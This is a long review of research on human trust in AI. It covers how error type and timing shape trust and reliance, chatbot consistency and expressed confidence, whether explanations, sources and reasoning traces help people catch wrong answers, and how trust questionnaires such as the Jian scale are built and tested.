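False alarms are usually more noticeable than misses, so it was unclear whether people were reacting to the type of error or to how noticeable it was. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this by making both types of error equally noticeable to 68 people who monitored drones with help from a collision avoidance aid. Trust fell by similar amounts with both kinds of unreliable aid. However, participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more, in the narrow sense, on the false-alarm-prone one, a difference that measuring trust alone would have missed.

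One system's errors can also affect how people use a neighbouring system. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026), Jackson asked participants to monitor two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other one less, even though it was perfectly reliable. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low specificity.

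The distinction also applies to chatbots. If the painkiller chatbot warns the man off a safe combination, he spends the night in pain, but if it approves a dangerous one, he may end up in hospital. He can't tell from an overall accuracy of 90 per cent which of these errors is more likely.

### Errors that come early or late

To study the timing of errors, researchers can keep the number of errors fixed and change when they occur, or let reliability rise or fall during the session. Participants usually see a series of correct and incorrect recommendations without being told that the system is changing. Researchers have to measure trust repeatedly, because a single questionnaire at the end would miss changes in trust during the session.

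In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people took a 40-trial memory test in which an automated aid advised them on which picture they had seen before. A failure by the aid changed their trust more than a success did.

If failures affect trust more than successes do, trust in a system that starts badly will be hard to regain. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had participants identify the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials. For one group, the reliability of the automated recommendations fell from 100 to 50 per cent, and trust started high and fell with it. For another, trust also declined, even though reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent.

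An experiment by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues may help to explain this. Trust seemed to rise when the system was more than about 70 per cent accurate and fall when it was less accurate. The group with improving recommendations started well below that level. The threshold probably depends on the task and on how well people can do it without help.

Trust ratings respond to changes in reliability more readily than behaviour does, according to *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024).

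### The same question twice

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Rewording the question can also change the answer. To measure *consistency*, a researcher asks each question several times, or in several wordings with the same meaning, and counts how often the answers agree. To vary it in an experiment, she could prepare two sets of answers with the same share of correct ones, making repeated answers agree in one set and often conflict in the other. Participants would have to see at least two answers to the same question, either side by side or after asking again, because they cannot notice inconsistency in an ordinary advice task, where they see only one answer per question.

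Two chatbots can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time. The first always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, while the second has an 80 per cent chance of being right each time it answers any question. If a user asks a yes-or-no question three times and takes the majority answer, the first chatbot's accuracy stays at 80 per cent, but the second's rises to about 90 per cent. When the second chatbot gives conflicting answers, the user can also tell that at least one is wrong. The first chatbot never contradicts itself, so it may seem more trustworthy.

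### Which answer is wrong?

A user who knows a chatbot's accuracy still needs some sign of which answers to doubt. Suppose two chatbots each answer ten questions about drug combinations and get eight right. One sounds certain every time, while the other flags three answers as uncertain, including the two that are wrong. The second chatbot's user can avoid both errors by checking those three answers with a pharmacist, but the first chatbot's user would have to check all ten to be equally safe.

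People who lack such a signal can be poor at sorting good advice from bad. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 participants 20 questions each about planning meals for people with diabetes. The AI's suggestions were right 77.5 per cent of the time. When the AI was right and participants had started with a wrong answer, they corrected it in 200 of 481 cases (42 per cent). When the AI was wrong and they had started with the right answer, they abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases (46 per cent).

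Expressed uncertainty could help users decide which answers to rely on if it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones and if users notice and understand it. An experimenter can show the model's real confidence score for each answer, make up a score, or change the wording from "the answer is" to "I'm not sure, but it may be".

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. Those who saw the model's confidence score relied on the model more when the score was high and less when it was low, but their final decisions did not become more accurate. A low score is a reason for people to use their own judgement, which only helps if they know something that the model doesn't.

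People can also judge a model's reliability from information other than its confidence score. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), Rechkemmer and Yin showed people a model's stated accuracy and its confidence, and later also its observed accuracy. Confidence affected how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it.

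In the diabetes study, one group of 18 people saw the AI's confidence level. Their decisions became more accurate and they rated the AI as more accurate, but their trust ratings did not change significantly. The group was small, and its members saw the confidence level when answering each question for the third time, so some of the improvement in their decisions may have come from reconsidering the question.

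Chatbots mostly express confidence in words, which may not match the model's internal confidence. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) measured internal confidence by the probability the model assigned to its answer. They asked people who read the answer with an explanation how likely it was to be right. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the readers' confidence and the model's. The *discrimination gap* is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the readers' does.

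Readers overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence. That internal confidence therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the usual explanations left out. Hedging every answer equally might have lowered readers' confidence, but it would not have helped them find the errors.

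### Why older results may not carry over to stronger models

Many of these experiments used systems that failed often, because a researcher needs errors to study reactions to errors. The best current models make far fewer mistakes on many of the tasks people give them. If a chatbot is right 98 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of participants in a 20-question session will never see it fail. A researcher can plant extra errors, but then she is studying a less reliable system than the one people use.

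Planted errors may also differ in kind from a real model's errors. An experimenter usually decides where planted errors go, whereas a real model's errors depend on the question, sometimes in ways that surprise people. Anthis and colleagues point out that AI can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard, and they question how far findings about simple algorithms extend to tools that take open-ended requests. They suggest that reliance depends partly on how well a user understands a tool's limits. People know what a calculator can do, for example, and use it without hesitation even though it is nothing like a person.

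Laboratory participants often learn the right answer within seconds, or at least get a score, but someone who asks a strong model a question beyond their own knowledge may never find out that the answer was wrong. A long run of apparently good answers also gives people less reason to check the next one. The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found came from watching a model repeatedly miss a narrow target, so it is a poor guide to how people will treat a system whose errors are rare and well written. With such a system, over-reliance on the occasional wrong answer is probably a greater danger than aversion.

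## How is explainability measured, and do explanations help people judge AI?

Explanations might help users notice the occasional wrong answer, because users can sometimes tell when the reasons given for it are bad. Many XAI researchers instead hope that explanations will make people trust AI more. Visser and colleagues describe the evidence for this "explainability-trust hypothesis" as mixed. They also point out that an explanation can indicate that a prediction is right or reveal that it is wrong, and that it should lower trust when it reveals an error.

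### What researchers vary and measure

Researchers use "explainability" to mean at least five things. The easiest to work with is the presence or type of an explanation, because the researcher decides what each participant sees. A loan applicant might see the factors that weighed most in the decision (a feature-based explanation), a few similar applications (example-based), a change that would have got her the loan (counterfactual), or the rule that the system applied. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that feature-based explanations were the most common type. They advise researchers to include a group that sees no explanation. Without one, a study can show which type worked best, but not whether any of them is better than no explanation.

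*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Researchers can test it without participants. If an explanation names low income as the main reason for rejecting a loan, they can raise the income figure and see whether the decision changes. With a chatbot, they can add a hint to the question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the chatbot's stated reasons mention it.

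Users are poor judges of whether an AI's explanations are faithful. In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, people who saw chatbot responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with faithful ones (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants to know. An auditor who suspects that a loan model discriminates needs the model's real reasons. But for someone asking a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, a true and checkable statement about the medicines would help even if the chatbot didn't use it to reach its answer.

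Participants can also rate how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how well they think they understand the system, often by agreeing or disagreeing with a single statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm".

Researchers can also test understanding by asking participants to predict what the model will do. Rong and colleagues list several versions of this test, here applied to a loan model:

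| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | "Will the model approve this applicant?" |
| Relative simulation | "Which of these three applicants will get the highest score?" |
| Manipulation | "Change this application so that the model approves it" |
| Feature importance query | "Does the model use the applicant's age?" |
| Marginal effects query | "Does a higher income make approval more likely?" |
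| Failure prediction | "Is the model wrong about this applicant?" |

People's ratings of their own understanding often don't match their test results. In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to raise these ratings but had mixed effects on test results. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that showing participants the inner workings of the university admissions algorithm mentioned earlier improved their test results but did not significantly change how well they thought they understood it. Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth".

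### When ratings and prediction tasks mislead

A test of understanding can also mislead researchers about how people will use a system. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a real decision about the fat content of meals with a prediction task, which they call a *proxy task* because it stands in for the decision the system is meant to support.

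In the proxy task, 183 people looked at photographs of 24 plates of food. They knew the true fat content and had to predict whether the AI would put it above a certain percentage. The explanation showed four plates the AI identified as similar for half the plates, and listed the ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half. The AI was simulated and made mistakes on six plates.

In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content of the same plates themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

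| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI that showed similar plates more in the proxy task, but trusted the AI that showed an ingredient list more in the real task. A designer who went by trust ratings from the real task would choose the ingredient list, and her users would catch fewer of the AI's errors. Prediction scores would not have helped her choose between the two. The differences in trust are small, at most a quarter of a point, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

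Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. Participants have to study the explanation to do the proxy task, but in the real task they can ignore it and accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the proxy task had found the ingredient list slightly more demanding. The researchers suspect that people in the real task avoided that effort by following the AI, and that they may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

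A follow-up study with eleven people supports this account. They did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as participants in the proxy task had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay closer attention. Thinking aloud is a standard way to study how people use an interface, but here it seems to have changed the behavior the researchers wanted to observe.

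### Explainability and trust across many studies

In Rong and colleagues' review, about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanations (or with random ones) found that explanations increased trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, mainly of non-generative AI, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust.

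A correlation of 0.20 means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance in trust, because the share of variance that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation. If ratings are normally distributed, about 56 per cent of users who rate explainability above the median would also be above the median in trust, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

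The results also differ widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78 per cent, which means that roughly 78 per cent of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies and the rest is chance. Based on their estimate of how widely the true correlations vary, 95 per cent of them should lie between about 0.01 and 0.37. Explainability is therefore almost unrelated to trust in some settings and moderately strongly related in others, and a designer can't tell from the average which applies to hers.

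Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. If participants rate both the explanation and their trust on the same form, those who like the system may rate both highly, which would produce a correlation even if the explanation had no effect on trust.

Atf and Lewis describe the other 30 studies as using qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, but they also write that they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics. They don't explain how these 30 studies supplied a correlation. Some figures for the main result are also inconsistent. For example, the test statistic for the average correlation is 17.1 in one place and 7.7 in another. The average is therefore best read as evidence of a weak positive link, not as an estimate accurate to two decimal places.

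Small studies can give a much more favourable impression of explanations. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports that average trust in a loan approval system was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. But only 15 people took part, split between four kinds of explanation, so each average comes from about four people. Participants also accepted the less accurate of two systems more readily when they could follow or question its reasoning, which is worrying if explanations are meant to help people notice a poor system.

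Explanations can also raise trust by hiding a fault. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people saw either truthful explanations that revealed a model's bias or misleading ones that hid it. People trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when the explanations were misleading. If researchers measured only trust, the misleading explanations would look very successful. To find out whether explanations help people judge AI, researchers have to look at what people do when the AI is wrong.

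### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the natural idea in XAI that people will judge a model better if it is simple and they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. Some participants saw its formula, while others saw only its inputs and prediction. The predictions were the same in every case, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

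For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the formula of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than other groups followed theirs, even though doing so would have improved their estimates.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Showing people the model's formula made them worse at correcting these errors, even though the formula was a faithful explanation of how the model calculated its prices.

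The later experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the strange layout.

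Explanations can also improve people's decisions without improving their judgement of the AI's advice. Suppose a person alone is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 90 per cent. If explanations lead her to accept every recommendation, her accuracy rises to 90 per cent, although she has stopped judging the advice. In the food experiment, explanations raised overall accuracy from 68 to 74 per cent, but participants would have scored 75 per cent if they had accepted every recommendation.

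In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Blindly agreeing with it would bring little benefit, while a person who could tell its good advice from bad could do better than either the person or the AI alone. Across three datasets, people with AI advice did outperform both, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

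Earlier studies seemed to show that explanations simply made people more likely to accept an AI's answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave the most developed reply in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh effort against benefit, not necessarily consciously, when choosing whether to do a task themselves, check the AI's answer or just accept it. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. People who don't want to do the task will then skip the explanation too.

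The argument fits in a simple inequality. Suppose someone thinks the AI is wrong with probability *q*, gains *b* by catching an error, and pays a cost *c*, in effort, to check. If checking always reveals an error, it is worth doing when

q × b > c

When a right answer earns a 50-cent bonus and the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the AI is wrong one time in fifty, checking is worth only one cent. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate AI, unless explanations also make checking easier.

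Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, as in earlier work. On hard mazes, people who saw explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance more, and a larger reward for accuracy also reduced it. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the task was harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

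Mazes suit this argument particularly well because following a proposed route is much easier than finding one. Checking a sudoku solution is also much easier than solving the puzzle. This applies less to the painkiller question, because the man can't tell whether the reasons are true just by reading them. An explanation has to make the *answer* easier to check, and for many questions that people ask a chatbot, text alone can't do that.

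### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

A link to a reliable source might make an AI's answer easier to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people, who answered factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw one example of each of the eight combinations, so Theta was right exactly half the time. Participants did not know this and received no feedback.

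The explanations came from ChatGPT, which the researchers asked to say why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't. This table gives the share of participants whose final answer agreed with Theta's:

| What participants saw | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

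When answers came without sources, an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points if Theta was right and by about 5 points if it was wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8, and the effect did not differ significantly for wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern, but this study tested the fluent paragraphs that chatbots produce by default.

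Sources had a more useful effect. When shown without an explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, although the rise for right answers was not significant by itself.

When shown only an answer, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen difficult questions, which fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when their intuitions are misleading, and explanations might do less harm on questions where intuition is more reliable.

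The best form of answer also depends on how often the chatbot is right. Theta was right 50 per cent of the time, and participants were correct 52.6 per cent of the time with sources alone and 47.7 per cent with an explanation alone. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would be correct about 69 per cent of the time with sources alone, 72 per cent with an explanation alone, and 74 per cent with both. Anything that persuaded people to accept the chatbot's advice would raise their score because most of the advice would be right, although explanations would still make them slightly more likely to accept each wrong answer.

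When Theta gave an explanation without sources, participants rated how well it justified its answer almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Bare answers scored below 3. When the explanation came with sources, the ratings differed a little, at 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones. Explanations also made participants less curious. After a bare right answer, 71 per cent wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28 per cent when the right answer came with an explanation.

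Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37 per cent of the time if they had clicked on a source and 24 per cent of the time if they had not. The links may not account for the whole gap, because people who click may be more careful. The sources were real and relevant because the researchers had taken them from an AI search engine and checked them for problems. In ordinary use, some links are broken or do not support the claim.

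Participants also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory (70 per cent) than when it was consistent (83 per cent). ChatGPT had contradicted itself in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

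Kim and colleagues had not planned these contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, a contradiction could plausibly help, because checking whether 213 is two-thirds of 430 takes a few seconds and no knowledge of South America. The explanation did not have to be faithful or even correct to be useful, as long as it contained something the reader could check. Most participants still accepted the contradictory answers, which suggests that many of them did not check.

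### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The trace may not faithfully show how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the trace. They wanted to know how traces, summaries and other explanations affect people who can't solve the problem themselves.

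The participants were high-school graduates who judged a model's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, another also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. A fourth group saw an argument that the answer was correct. The last group saw a *two-sided explanation*, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

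Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They also report the share of wrong answers that people accepted, a measure of over-reliance. These sound alike, but they lead to different verdicts:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Supporting argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
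| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

(The paper's figures for recall and overall accuracy imply slightly different shares of wrong answers accepted, such as 53 per cent for the answer alone.)

Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who saw only the answers would accept about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so about 47 per cent of the answers they accepted would be wrong. With a supporting argument, people would accept 74 right answers and 58 wrong ones, so 44 per cent would be wrong. This percentage, called false trust, fell because people accepted many more right answers, even though they also accepted more wrong ones. The supporting argument is therefore the worst of the five conditions by the number of wrong answers accepted, but better than no explanation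 by false trust.

Palod and colleagues' table shows that false trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, yet they write that reasoning traces and supporting arguments increased it. In a footnote, they suggest that people in the answer-only group knew too little about the subject to tell right answers from wrong ones. That may be true, but the researchers chose people with limited knowledge for every group, and the footnote's explanation does not change the comparison.

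People accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers both with a full trace and with no explanation, so this measure doesn't support the criticism of traces either. But they accepted many more right answers with the trace than with no explanation. Overall, 60.4 per cent of judgements were correct with a full trace, the same as with arguments for and against, but the arguments led people to reject more wrong answers and accept fewer right ones. Which explanation is better depends on whether accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one does more harm.

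All of these comparisons rest on few judgements. With 25 people and four wrong answers each, every figure in the wrong-answer column comes from about 100 judgements. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be about 7 percentage points, but the real figure is larger because judgements by the same person tend to be alike. The gap between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone is also about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. A study would need more than 180 people in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a gap this size. The evidence is somewhat firmer that people accept more right answers when they see a full trace, since that rise was about 15 points.

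The ratings from this study again show how little people can tell about whether an explanation is faithful. Participants said the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer for 83 per cent of the supporting arguments, but for only 56.5 per cent of the full traces. A different model had written the supporting arguments afterwards, after being told which answer to defend, so they contained no information about how the first model had reached its answer. If researchers used this rating to measure explainability, these one-sided arguments would score highest, even though people accepted the most wrong answers when shown them.

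Participants' judgements were also less accurate when they found a trace helpful. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, and 56 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 36 per cent, and 67 per cent of their judgements were correct. Perhaps traces tend to be confusing when the model is failing to solve the problem, and readers can notice this without following the mathematics.

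Two-sided explanations could work in a similar way. In an example from the study, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer only listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting to halve the result. If the answer had been wrong, the arguments against it might have included an actual error, and a reader could notice that this objection was specific rather than vague. For the man with the bad back, a two-sided answer about ibuprofen would have to mention that the drug can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of some blood pressure tablets. He still couldn't work out for himself whether to take it, but he would know what to ask a pharmacist.

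## What do trust questionnaires measure?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly and usually ask people about it. Ueno and colleagues, whose estimate Scharowski and colleagues cite in their 2025 study, found that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use a questionnaire. Participants rate a series of short statements, or *items*, such as these:

- "I am confident in the system"
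- "The system is reliable"
- "I am wary of the system"

All three come from a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, which researchers still use more than any other. Participants answer each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers traditionally reverse the answers to the negative items, so that a 7 for "wary" counts as a 1, and then average all twelve. The average is meaningful only if the twelve items measure the same thing.

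### How researchers build and test a scale

Researchers ideally start from a definition of the concept, write more items than they need, and try them out on a large group of people. They then drop items that confuse people or are only weakly related to the rest.

Researchers use *factor analysis* to look for unobserved influences, called factors, that would explain why people's answers to some items correlate. An item's *loading* is the strength of its relationship with a factor. If "confident" has a loading of 0.9 on a single trust factor and "reliable" has a loading of 0.8, answers to the two items should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A one-factor model of a 12-item scale gives 66 such predictions, one for each pair of items, which researchers compare with the actual correlations. In *exploratory* factor analysis, researchers use the data to help decide the number of factors, while in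 *confirmatory* factor analysis they test a grouping of items that they chose beforehand.

Internal consistency is the degree to which the items vary together. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items, *k*, and (if all items vary equally) on their average correlation, *r*:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A long scale can have a high alpha even when its items are weakly related. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.3 reach an alpha of 0.84, and researchers generally regard an alpha above 0.8 as good.

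To test sensitivity, researchers show people a better or worse version of a system and check whether the scores differ. A scale can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong concept. For example, items about how much people like a company might also produce consistent answers, and the scores might rise when the company's product improves. Researchers therefore compare the scores with other measures, including behaviour.

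### Twelve statements from a list of words

The 12-item scale first appeared in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force. Earlier questionnaires had relied on their authors' theories of trust, and Jian and colleagues wanted to base theirs on data. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first helped select words connected with trust. Then 120 people rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust, and another 30 people rated the similarity of 435 pairs made from 30 of these words.

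The researchers grouped words that people had rated as similar, and wrote a statement for each group. "Sneaky" and "steal" became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". "The system is reliable" came from a group that included "honesty" and "reliability", but also "friendship" and "love".

None of these participants rated an actual system. Jian and colleagues called the result a "proposed" scale and recommended testing whether scores fall when a system gets worse and people rely on it less.

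They also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because the words' average ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at −0.95 or −0.96. However, different people rated the words for trust and for distrust. The correlation shows that English speakers regard the words "trust" and "distrust" as opposites, but not whether one person can both trust and distrust the same system.

The scale became the default anyway. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, counted more than 1,400 citations. It is probably popular because it is short, "the system" can mean anything from an autopilot to a chatbot, and researchers who use it can compare their results with earlier studies.

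By current standards, the development of the Jian scale had large gaps. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) is one of a series of expert ratings of scales for human-robot interaction, based on a 13-point checklist. The database gives the Jian scale six points, partly because the original paper doesn't define trust or report any test of validity. The TiA, a newer scale with 19 items, gets eight. It defines trust, but the experts judged that its items don't capture that definition. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the Jian scale is also skewed towards positive ratings.

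### One factor or two?

Scharowski and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of the Jian scale with AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI was trustworthy in one video and untrustworthy in the other. The trustworthy chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the untrustworthy one said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The trustworthy car drove safely through a city, while the untrustworthy one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the scale, which had been reworded to say "AI" instead of "system".

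The researchers then compared a one-factor model with a model that separated the seven positive items (trust) from the five negative ones (distrust):

| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the correlations a model predicts and the correlations in the data. The RMSEA also measures misfit, but penalises needlessly complicated models. The CFI measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. The one-factor model failed on all three. The two-factor model fit clearly better, but its RMSEA was still well above the desired value, so it doesn't fully describe people's answers.

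Internal consistency was high for both the trust items (alpha of 0.94) and the distrust items (0.88). The published figures also imply an alpha of about 0.94 for all twelve items combined into a single score, although a one-factor model fits them badly. A researcher who checks only alpha would therefore miss the poor fit.

The scale easily distinguished good AI from bad. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81 respectively. But almost any questionnaire would distinguish a chatbot that knows the colour of the sky from one that doesn't. The result is little evidence that the scale could distinguish a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Participants only watched the videos, and they rated the risk in the good chatbot's video at 8 out of 100. Lee and See's definition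 of trust requires vulnerability, so by that definition there was hardly any trust to measure in that condition.

Spain and colleagues found the same two groups of items in 2008 with 60 students who used an automated aid, and Wright and colleagues found them in 503 questionnaires from 91 people who worked with autonomous agents in military simulations. In both studies, the item "I am familiar with the system" fitted worst, which makes sense because someone can be familiar with a bad system.

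### Distrust or negative wording?

All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive, so the second factor might only reflect the wording. Some people misread negative statements, and others tend to agree with whatever they read. A careless participant who answers 6 to every item appears to have high trust and high distrust. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that wording has distorted the factors in questionnaires about usability and the look of websites.

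Their best evidence for a real difference comes from participants' emotions. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative emotions correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. If distrust were just low trust, each emotion would correlate about equally strongly with both, in opposite directions. But the emotion questionnaire also consists of positive and negative words. People who readily endorse negative words would score high on both distrust and negative emotions, so wording could explain some of this pattern too.

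The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. If the two were perfect opposites, random error would weaken the correlation only to about −0.9, given the scores' internal consistency. The rest of the gap could again come from a real difference between trust and distrust or from the wording.

Wright and colleagues examined how trust and distrust scores relate to perceived errors in a study of 20 people who completed four trials each. Those who thought the system made more errors reported less trust in every trial, but distrust was significantly related to perceived errors only in the first trial. With 20 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

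They also report that trust and distrust changed differently over the four trials. Average trust was 4.7, 5.0, 5.2 and 4.5, and average distrust was close to the reverse, at 2.4, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.6. Their statistical test would have found a difference even if distrust were exactly the reverse of trust, because one score goes up when the other goes down.

A better test would separate meaning from wording by adding negatively worded trust items, such as "I would not feel comfortable depending on this AI", and positively worded distrust items, such as "It is wise to double-check this AI". If the items still grouped by meaning, the distrust factor would be more than an artefact of wording. Another test would be to find a change to the system that affects distrust but not trust. In the video experiment, good and bad behaviour affected both by similar amounts.

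Scharowski and colleagues argue that theory, not statistics alone, should decide whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. They draw on work by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and by Lewicki and colleagues, who treat them as separate and think a person can hold both at once. They give the example of a user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. This example is not very convincing, because a researcher could also explain it with a single scale from distrust to trust by asking about each task separately.

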